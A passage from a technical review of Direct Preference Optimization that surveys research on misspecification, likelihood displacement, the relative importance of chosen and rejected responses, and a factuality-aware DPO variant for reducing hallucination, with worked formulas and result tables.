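Even perfect labels don't guarantee a good result under these conditions. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example with three responses, A, B and C, worth 2, 3 and 1 points. The model starts with equal probabilities and has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, which makes the three probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A always lowers B. If the labels correctly reflect the scores but nearly all the comparisons are between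 A and C, the data mostly favour A, and DPO raises it. With beta at 0.5, A would go from a third to about 87%, while B, the best response, would fall to under 2%. The average score would drop from 2 to 1.9.

Real models have billions of parameters, but far fewer than there are possible responses. Gopalan and colleagues show that in that case DPO finds the closest fit the network can express, weighting each comparison by how often it appears. By the same reasoning, if 90% of the planted errors in a dataset are false dates, DPO will favour getting dates right when the model can't fit every comparison. The mix of errors can therefore affect the result even when every label is correct.

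### Why nearly identical pairs can lower both probabilities

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response even as it widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues call this drop likelihood displacement. Researchers have linked it to similarity between the two responses, so it may affect injected pairs, because an entity swap produces two responses that are almost the same.

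The cause lies in how the two pushes overlap. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out how each probability changes during training. Write $s_w$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and $s_l$ for the same quantity for the rejected response. For DPO on a single pair,

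$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \beta w\left(\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - \langle s_w, s_l\rangle\right), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \beta w\left(\langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \lVert s_l\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term on the left is the effect of raising the chosen response's probability. The second, the inner product $\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$, is the side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability. It is large when the two gradients point the same way.

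Suppose $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, so their inner product is 1.35. Ignoring the common factor $\beta w$, the log-probability of the chosen response changes at a rate of $1 - 1.35 = -0.35$ and that of the rejected response at $1.35 - 2.25 = -0.90$. Both responses become less likely, but the gap widens, so the loss falls.

Similar gradients lower the chosen response's probability only if the rejected response's gradient is longer. If the two were equally long, the chosen response would gain a little probability. When they are nearly parallel, a slight difference in length is enough to turn that gain into a loss. With a cosine of 0.99, the rejected response's gradient has to be just over 1% longer. Injected errors may well make it that much longer, because a false name is usually less probable than the true one, and improbable words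 tend to produce larger gradients.

Razin and colleagues showed how severe the effect can be by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". "No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing, so training the model against "Never" made negative answers in general less likely. By analogy, training a model to prefer "approved in 2019" over "approved in 2017" might make both years less likely and a third year more likely.

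Razin and colleagues ran a larger test on requests that a model should refuse. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and marked the better one as chosen. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make it refuse.

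### What kind of similarity matters?

The similarity that causes displacement may not be visible in the wording. Pal and colleagues' 2024 method, DPO-Positive, adds a term to the loss to keep the chosen response probable. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues thought that one cause of displacement was pairs with a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues tested this by sorting a general preference dataset by edit distance and training on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. Edit distance did not predict displacement, and in almost every group the chosen responses became more likely.

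They had more success with a score based on the model's internal vectors, called hidden embeddings, which it computes before predicting each word. If $H_w$ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

This has the same form as Chen and colleagues' condition for the chosen response to lose probability, but uses embeddings instead of gradients. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups of pairs with higher scores. In the refusal test, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals.

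The edit-distance result is limited evidence about injected pairs, because the responses in a general preference dataset are separate attempts at the same request, and even the most similar ones probably differ by much more than a single date. Razin and colleagues tested refusals and one-word answers, not summaries with planted errors. The theory is a good reason to check for displacement when training on injected pairs, but it doesn't prove that displacement will be harmful.

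### What later work found about displacement

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect and offered different explanations. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the chosen response's probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected one's fell throughout. Checking only the early part of training would miss the decline in the chosen response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the effect to the logarithm in the loss, which amplifies changes in the rejected response's probability as that probability shrinks. Driving it towards zero can reduce the loss almost regardless of what happens to the chosen response.

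Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that displacement is sometimes useful. When preferences involve many qualities, as in general instruction-following, the model may need to spread its probability over more responses, which takes some away from those that were most probable. They compared DPO with a variant that raises the chosen response's probability while holding down the rejected one's. On WildBench, a test of general instructions, the variant scored about 1,130 after training on either of two datasets, while ordinary DPO scored 1,137 to 1,149 at several values of beta. The variant did better on a group of eight question-answering tests, which mostly require knowledge.

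This matters for hallucination because Won and colleagues expect rankings by factual correctness to require concentrating probability on the best answers rather than spreading it. If they are right, a fall in the chosen response's probability is a worse sign when training for factuality than for general helpfulness. The evidence is indirect because they trained on general instructions and used factual questions only for testing.

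Researchers have also proposed changes to the loss. DPO gives equal weight to raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. Chen and colleagues rebalance the two during training so that the rejected response becomes less likely without dragging down the chosen one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that avoid driving both probabilities to zero. The problem remains open, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls it critical. The paper suggests that pairs of very similar responses may contain useful information but be unsuited to any loss that only widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

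### Does a separate reward model make training less sensitive?

DPO trains the language model only on the responses in its dataset, while RLHF trains it on new responses scored by a reward model. If the chosen responses in the dataset are mediocre but better than the rejected ones, a reward model trained on the same pairs can learn what made them better and give a higher score to a new response that is even better. With unlimited data and models that can represent anything, the two methods would reach the same optimum.

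*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) tested this on general instructions, using a language model with only 160 million parameters. For the high-quality dataset, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and a large existing reward model scored them. The best became the chosen response, and a random one of the other 15 became the rejected response. For the low-quality dataset, the model wrote only two responses to each prompt, and the better one became the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response. A mixed dataset took half its prompts from each. The same reward model ranked the responses in all three datasets, so they differed in text quality, not label accuracy.

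The researchers trained the language model with DPO and with RLHF on the high-quality and mixed data, repeating each run five times. DPO did worse when trained on the mixed data, while RLHF, using a small reward model trained on the same pairs, did about equally well with both. This supports the idea that DPO is more sensitive to poor text than RLHF, although the two methods' overall scores were comparable. The large reward model also graded the results, and the experiment did not measure hallucination.

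Morimura and colleagues then used a reward model to clean the data for DPO. Before each pass through the dataset, the language model wrote a response to each prompt, and they discarded the pair if the reward model scored that response above the chosen one. With a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, filtered DPO on the mixed data matched ordinary DPO on the high-quality data. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a separate dataset of helpful conversations, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response over the original model's 62.8% of the time with filtering and 54.3% without. The reward model was trained on the same pairs it filtered, so those pairs contained information about quality that plain DPO did not use.

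Later theory suggests that neither method is always safer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can express the true scores but the language model can't express the ideal behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the language model can express the ideal behaviour but the reward model can't express the true scores, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. When neither model is adequate, which method does better varies from case to case. Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example is a case of the first kind. A reward model could learn that B is worth 3 points, and RLHF would then never lower the average score.

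Shi and colleagues find that, with limited data, reward models have an advantage over DPO when the true score depends on only a few features of a response. In their example, DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of pairs. A suitable reward model can achieve an error of about $k \log d / n$, where $k$ is the number of features that matter. If 5 features out of 1,000 matter, these quantities are $1{,}000/n$ and about $35/n$, ignoring constants. Faithfulness might depend on only a few features, since one wrong entity can make an otherwise good summary unfaithful. But the result comes from a simplified linear model, and a reward model benefits only if it is trained to use a small set of features.

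Reviews now treat it as a practical fact that data quality affects DPO more than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF most often uses. Pan and colleagues cite the study by Morimura and colleagues and two others from 2024 as evidence. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers typically reserve DPO for clean data and models that have already had some preference training. It names DPO's weak robustness to label noise as the main obstacle to replacing PPO on large, noisy datasets.

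## Does the chosen response matter more than the rejected one?

Two research groups ran DPO on the same open model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result, and that the rejected ones matter much less. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, concluded that the difference between the two responses can be enough to improve the model, even if neither is better than what it already writes. Their measurements conflict less, because in both studies the model gains less when the chosen responses are well below its own level, and widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses eventually stops helping much. Most of this evidence concerns general quality, but the few tests on hallucination suggest that a model can learn to make fewer false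 claims even from pairs in which both responses contain false claims.

### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, two public collections of general requests. They gathered five responses to each prompt, scored them with a large reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. On UltraFeedback, average scores were −0.93 for the best responses, −8.54 for the worst, and between −3.22 and −4.90 for the other three groups.

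In one set of runs, the rejected response always came from the worst tier while the chosen response improved from the low tier to the best. In another, the chosen response was always the best and the rejected response varied. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, each averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to another model's. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the version used here measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers on a list.

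| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Improving the chosen responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while changing the rejected ones moved the score by at most 2.9. The difference was smaller on TruthfulQA, where the corresponding figures were 6.1 and 3.6 points. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend when the rejected responses vary, but on UltraFeedback, the scores for AlpacaEval, general knowledge and instruction following all fall at every step as the rejected responses get better.

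Much of the chosen response's larger effect comes from AlpacaEval. Across Pan and colleagues' five tests, moving the chosen response from low to best added 4.4 points on average, and moving the rejected one from high to worst added 2.3. Without AlpacaEval, the gains were 2.9 and about 2.2. On Open Assistant 2, TruthfulQA scores varied by less than two points in either set of runs, with no clear advantage for better chosen responses.

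### Separating quality from the gap

When the rejected response stays at the worst tier, improving the chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so those runs can't separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback, varying the quality of the chosen responses and the size of the gap.

Better chosen responses raised AlpacaEval by 2.3 to 4.0 points for each point on the reward model's scale, while worse rejected responses raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. When the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses was held roughly constant, better chosen responses raised AlpacaEval by 7.1 points if the gap was small and 8.7 if it was large. Widening the gap raised it by 3.0 to 4.6 points, but part of that gain probably came from the somewhat better chosen responses in the wide-gap datasets. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap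 added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one for general conversation. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because the comparison left out TruthfulQA and the reward model scored overall quality. A well-written answer with one false date could easily score higher than a clumsy but accurate one.

Pan and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect rejected responses to matter little. In their formula for the DPO optimum, a response's probability depends on how often it appears among the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. If 0.1% of the chosen responses are gibberish, training nearly eliminates gibberish whether it makes up 20% or 40% of the rejected ones.

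But this only works for errors that are rare among the chosen responses. If 10% of the chosen summaries contain a false date, the formula predicts no change in false dates when 10% of the rejected summaries also contain one, and a large reduction when 30% do. So the content of the rejected responses should matter a great deal for hallucinations that also occur in the chosen ones.

### When DPO becomes imitation

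Pan and colleagues also showed that DPO comes close to SFT on the chosen responses when those responses stay fixed and the model being trained writes a new rejected response at every step.

The weight on each pair stays near one half if beta is small and the model has not moved far. When the rejected responses come from the current model, the pushes against them then average out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

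The sum is zero because the model's probabilities always add up to one, whatever its parameters. Only the push towards the chosen responses remains, along with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

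Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's.

The experiments are fairly consistent with this result. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best-tier responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval and 57.1 on TruthfulQA, while DPO with newly written rejected responses scored 37.6 and 58.0. Scores on the other three tests differed by less than half a point.

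Pairs made by hallucination injection don't meet the condition, because their rejected responses are not typical samples of the model's writing. The push against them therefore does not average out. Pan and colleagues' own results suggest that such a push can help. With the same best-tier chosen responses, training with worst-tier rejected responses gave 62.2 on TruthfulQA, about four points more than training with the model's current output as the rejected response.

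### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues tested whether the difference in quality within a pair, which they call the delta, is enough to improve a model. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model with a public rating near or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained two Llama models on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, as one might expect from imitating weaker models. DPO on the pairs, with the same chosen responses, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 57.8 and scored 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

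In another test, the chosen responses were the 8-billion-parameter model's own and the rejected ones came from the smaller model. No chosen response could be better than what the 8-billion-parameter model already produced, yet its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The differences are small, but they suggest that the gain depends on which response is labeled as chosen, and not just on more training.

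Geng and colleagues found a much larger effect in an artificial experiment that defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one increased it to 81.1. The model wrote 1.1 headings when the labels were reversed, and 6.1 when both responses had three headings.

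The DPO loss rewards the model for moving in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and doesn't make it stop once it matches the chosen one. This can make a model better than its training examples, but it can also make the model overshoot. The model trained to prefer three headings over two turned nearly every word into a heading. If the chosen responses in a factuality dataset are usually more cautious than the rejected ones, the same mechanism could produce a model that asserts very little.

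### Matching a much more expensive dataset

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale. The developers of Tülu 3 had built a preference dataset for Tülu-3-8B-SFT using responses from large models, which GPT-4o ranked at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but generated new pairs, using Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct for every chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter version for every rejected one. They did not check which response was better in any pair.

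The average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 for those in the original data. The method also improved another base model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with weak pairs and to 54.8 with its own developers' data.

Two of the tests concern factuality. On PopQA, which asks short factual questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only 15.7% correctly. Tülu's score still rose from 29.6% to 31.7% after training on that model's responses, so learning from a less knowledgeable model did not damage Tülu's recall. Tülu's score on TruthfulQA rose from 46.8 to 57.7.

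Accurate labels seem to matter more for truthfulness than for overall quality. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, it disagreed with about a fifth of the original labels. Training on its labels left the overall average about the same, at 62.9, but raised the TruthfulQA score to 62.4. That is as high as the score Pan and colleagues got with their best chosen responses, starting from the same score of 46.8.

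### How good does the chosen response have to be?

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always wrote the chosen response. Performance improved as the average quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. *Instruction Quality Matters (2026)* gives a possible reason. Once the model being trained can easily tell the two responses in a pair apart, that pair has little further effect on training, so better rejected responses can make pairs more informative.

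The quality of the chosen responses also had a threshold, at roughly the level of the model being trained. Responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was far weaker than Tülu, still helped, but less than the size of the quality gap predicted. Above the threshold, stronger chosen responses added little. For each chosen model, Geng and colleagues compared only the best result from any of its pairings. Larger models had more possible partners and so more chances of a high score, which makes the levelling off more convincing.

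Two datasets made the model worse. Both had chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the next two sizes down, and with both, the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

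They also proved a version of their hypothesis for a much simpler model, a classifier with one weight per input feature. A "student" classifier trains on labels from two "teachers", preferring those of the better one. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for how closely the weights of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher align with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for their errors, meaning the parts of their weights, scaled to length 1, that point away from the correct direction. The condition for improvement is

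$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

Suppose the student is at 0.8, the chosen teacher at 0.6 and the rejected teacher at 0.5. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, $\kappa$ is $0.1 \times 0.36 = 0.036$, so the student can improve even though both teachers are worse than it is. If instead the chosen teacher's error points in the same direction as the student's, and the rejected teacher's is still unrelated, the inner product of the chosen teacher's and student's errors is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Then $\kappa$ is about −0.35, and training moves the student in the wrong direction.

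With many features, errors in random directions almost never line up like this, so most pairs of teachers satisfy the condition. Language models' errors are less random, because the models learn from similar text and can pick up the same misconceptions. If the chosen responses repeat one of the student's misconceptions and the rejected ones don't, training should reinforce that misconception, no matter how good the chosen responses are on average.

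### Where the two accounts conflict

The two groups disagree about whether to keep improving chosen responses once they match the model's own level. The base model can't explain this difference, because both groups used Tülu-3-8B-SFT for their main experiments. They mostly agree about rejected responses, since both found that making them worse eventually brings little benefit.

The answer depends partly on the measure. Pan and colleagues' clearest gains are on AlpacaEval, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged results from 11 tests, including AlpacaEval. The range of response quality also differed. Pan and colleagues selected the best of several responses to each prompt, while Geng and colleagues used whatever a given model wrote. Selecting by reward model favours the traits that model scores highly, and the AlpacaEval judge may score much the same traits highly.

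Studies conflict on whether the quality of the chosen responses limits how good a model can become. Pan and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses. But in Geng and colleagues' tests, Tülu's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76.0% to 81.5% after training on chosen responses from a model that scored 75.7%. Pan and colleagues' formula allows this. With beta at 1 and rejected responses from the reference model, the optimum reproduces the chosen responses. With beta at 0.1, the value they used in their experiments, the optimum exaggerates the difference between chosen and rejected responses and can go well beyond the chosen ones.

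### Replies from 2026

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that preference pairs from only two models often work badly. They took a dataset in which a judge had ranked responses from many models and replaced those responses with ones from a larger and a smaller model of the same family. Trained on the original data, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained an average of 4.8 points across four tests and 4.5 points on TruthfulQA. When it was trained on data from two models, its average score across the four tests fell by 0.1 points and its TruthfulQA score rose by only 0.3, averaged over several model pairings.

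They blame habits of style. If the model that writes all the chosen responses has a feature $f$, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the other model has it in a share $p_r$, then the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones contain bullet points, picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen one 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't remove this difference. In one pairing of models, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. On mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate the chosen from the rejected responses for one pairing.

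When Curci and colleagues used nine models instead of two, without a judge, the average improved for three of the four models they trained, but the results stayed well below those from the original data. Style is therefore probably only part of the problem. They did not test whether removing the stylistic features improved training, and they did not repeat Geng and colleagues' experiment on Tülu.

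The same formula applies to injected pairs if a language model rewrites only the rejected summaries. This fits Lakara and colleagues' explanation of their result with heavy injection.

Other work supports the delta hypothesis for reasoning. According to *Olmo 3 (2025)*, a technical report on a family of open models, further SFT on reasoning text from the larger Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but pairing the same text with much weaker responses gave useful preference data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B separately on pairs from each of three families of weaker models, then merged the resulting changes. The merged model gained 6.8 points on reasoning tests, 2.1 more than with the best single family. Training on all the pairs together worked less well than training on the best family alone, so adding more generators is not always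 enough.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chosen answer has to be correct. The researchers sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of the four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. The larger model's accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% with correct answers chosen over incorrect ones, and to 71.9% with incorrect answers on both sides. Even choosing incorrect answers over correct ones helped slightly.

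That last result fits neither account well, since it suggests that some of the gain has little to do with which answer is right. Lee and colleagues think the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. On science questions outside the training material, the two combinations with incorrect rejected answers scored 57.1% and 57.3%, compared with 56.6% and 56.7% for the two with correct rejected answers. If anything, whether the rejected answer was correct mattered more there than whether the chosen one was, though the differences are tiny.

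### Pairs in which both responses are wrong

The closest test on hallucination comes from an earlier paper, *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024). Yao, Ding and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of three language models, discarded the correct ones, and had GPT-4o judge which of two wrong answers was less wrong. They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on 4,000 of these pairs for each type of task.

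In one task, the model wrote biographies, and each was scored by the share of its claims that Wikipedia passages supported. Among biographies that still counted as wrong, the average score was 53% before training. It rose to between 66% and 68% after training on pairs of the model's own biographies labeled by GPT-4o, and to just under 70% when the labels were based on the score itself. Every chosen biography contained errors, but the model still learned to make a smaller share of false claims.

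The test set covered only about 60 people, and the model may have raised its score partly by writing less. Tian and colleagues' biography experiment helps address the concern about length, because their model made more correct claims as well as fewer false ones, even though many of their chosen biographies must also have contained errors.

Accurate labels also helped with biographies. Yao and colleagues found a clear link between label accuracy and improvement on that task, but only a weak one across all tasks. GPT-4o was much worse at judging its own biographies than Llama's. Even among the tenth of pairs where its scores differed most, it picked the less wrong biography 80% of the time for Llama's and 59% for its own.

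Training the model to prefer correct answers over wrong ones raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 80.5% on a knowledge test, in which it fills three blanks with entities that satisfy a set of facts. Training on wrong answers alone raised accuracy to at most 62.7%. On a puzzle about finding the shortest path through a network, wrong answers alone did slightly better, at 30.3% compared with 26.8% for preferring correct answers over wrong ones. Yao and colleagues did not run this comparison on biographies, where correct examples would have been hard to find because fewer than 3% of the model's biographies counted as correct before training.

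## What happens when hallucinated text is marked as preferred?

DPO can make a model hallucinate more when hallucinated text is marked as preferred. Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models on preference pairs without correcting the labels, and five of the seven hallucinated more afterwards. When they retrained four of those five with the faulty labels swapped, the hallucination rate returned to about its starting level or fell below it.

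Hallucinated text can be marked as preferred in two ways. The labels may be reversed, so that a false response is chosen over a true one. Or the chosen response may be better than the rejected one but still contain some false sentences. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, similarly distinguish wrongly ordered pairs from low-quality responses. Swapping the labels fixes only the first problem, because in the second the better response is already the chosen one.

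### Swapping reversed pairs

Chaduvula and colleagues call their method F-DPO, for factuality-aware DPO. They began with about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork Reward-Preference collection, which people and models had ranked by general preference. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every response as factual or hallucinated, which gives four kinds of pair:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What F-DPO does |
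|---|---|---|
| Factual | Hallucinated | Keeps the order and adds a margin |
| Hallucinated | Factual | Swaps the two, then adds a margin |
| Factual | Factual | Applies ordinary DPO |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Applies ordinary DPO |

To get more pairs with a clear factual difference, the researchers had a language model add two or three subtle errors to correct answers while keeping them fluent and confident. They merged these with the original pairs, sampled each kind, and swapped the labels on reversed pairs, where the hallucinated response was marked as preferred. The final dataset has 45,000 pairs: 20,000 in which only the rejected response is hallucinated, 15,000 in which both responses are factual, and 10,000 in which both are hallucinated. The researchers do not report how many of the 20,000 were originally reversed, so it is unclear how noisy the labels were for ordinary DPO.

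Under the labelling prompt, GPT-4o-mini must mark a response as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or impossible to verify, even if nothing in it is false. A one-word answer such as "Canberra" could therefore be marked as hallucinated. Some of the swaps may have rewarded fuller answers instead of truer ones.

### Why a margin of 100 keeps the gradient on

The margin makes the model separate factual from hallucinated responses by more than ordinary DPO would ask. Let $d$ be 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated, −1 if only the chosen one is, and 0 if both have the same label. In the notation used earlier, the loss is

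$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{c(y_w)}{c(y_l)} - \lambda d\right)\right)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the margin. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend 100. The weight that each pair has in a training step becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\lambda d}\left(c(y_w)/c(y_l)\right)^{\beta}}$$

The paper does not report its beta. If it was 0.1, a pair with $d = 1$ starts with a weight of 0.99995, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary pair. Once the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown 1,000-fold, the ordinary pair's weight falls to about a third, while the weight of the pair with the margin would still be above 0.999. That weight would not fall to one half until the odds had grown by a factor of $e^{100}$, a 44-digit number. The model never gets that far, so these pairs keep nearly their full weight throughout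 training.

In effect, the margin replaces DPO's weighting with a constant weight. That carries some risk, since Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without its weighting can make a model's writing degenerate. The constant weight also explains why the margin's exact value matters little. With beta at 0.1, the starting weight is 0.73 for a margin of 10, 0.88 for 20 and 0.99 for 50, and Chaduvula and colleagues found similar performance for margins between 50 and 100. They say that returns diminish above 100, but their reported tests stop at 100.

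If the code follows the printed formula, the margin would also limit the harm from reversed pairs that nobody has swapped. For those, $d$ is −1 and the starting weight is about 0.00005, so the model would learn almost nothing from them. Swapping them as well as using the margin would let the model learn from them in the right direction.

### How much the corrections helped

GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained models' answers to held-out prompts, this time with lenient instructions. The table gives the hallucination rate, the share of answers that scored below 5 out of 10.

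| Model | Before training | DPO | Swapping only | Margin only | Both (F-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | not run | not run | 0.300 |
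| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | not run | not run | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO lowered the hallucination rate only for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, the two models that initially hallucinated most. Qwen3-8B's answers also scored very low for helpfulness before training, so the benefit of DPO fixing some general fault in them may have outweighed the harm from reversed pairs.

Swapping by itself helped all five models on which the researchers tested it. It more than halved Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate, and adding the margin lowered the rate to 0.008. The margin contributed more than swapping did for most models, though Gemma-2-9B did best with swapping alone. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B have the same factuality score, hallucination rate and win rate in the margin-only condition, so one of these results may be a copying error.

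F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model. But with F-DPO's corrections, Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it had before any training.

F-DPO's gains over DPO are too large to be chance. Chaduvula and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B three times with each method, and the average hallucination rates were 0.413 for DPO and 0.292 for F-DPO, with standard errors below 0.01. F-DPO also doesn't need the whole dataset. With a quarter of the pairs, it lowered Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate to 0.050, compared with 0.080 for ordinary DPO with all of them.

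### Do the scores measure hallucination?

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. The researchers compared its scores with human ratings on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8. That is good agreement, but GPT-4o-mini may still have made the same mistakes in labelling and scoring.

A bigger concern is that the factuality score also seems to reward refusing harmful requests. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for a playful guide to settling a divorce without lawyers or the authorities noticing. The ordinary DPO model wrote one, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality, mainly because the answer encouraged illegal and unethical behaviour. In another example, an F-DPO model refused to help break an agency's encryption and scored 9. If the test set contains many such prompts, part of the measured drop in hallucination comes from more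 refusals.

The results on AlpacaEval's 805 general requests fit that suspicion. GPT-4o-mini also scored these responses, but the changes were much smaller. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of six of the seven models, usually by a point or less. F-DPO lowered the rate for four models and raised it for three. The rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the main test, rose from 0.017 to 0.030.

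The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA can be scored without a judge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at picking the one true answer was 50.0% at the start, 47.2% after ordinary DPO, 58.5% after F-DPO, and 39.3% after SFT on factually correct answers. The paper reports identical figures for two multiple-choice measures in every row, which suggests a scoring error. Still, as in the main test, uncorrected preferences made the model less truthful and corrected ones made it more truthful.

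### Do pairs with two hallucinated responses help?

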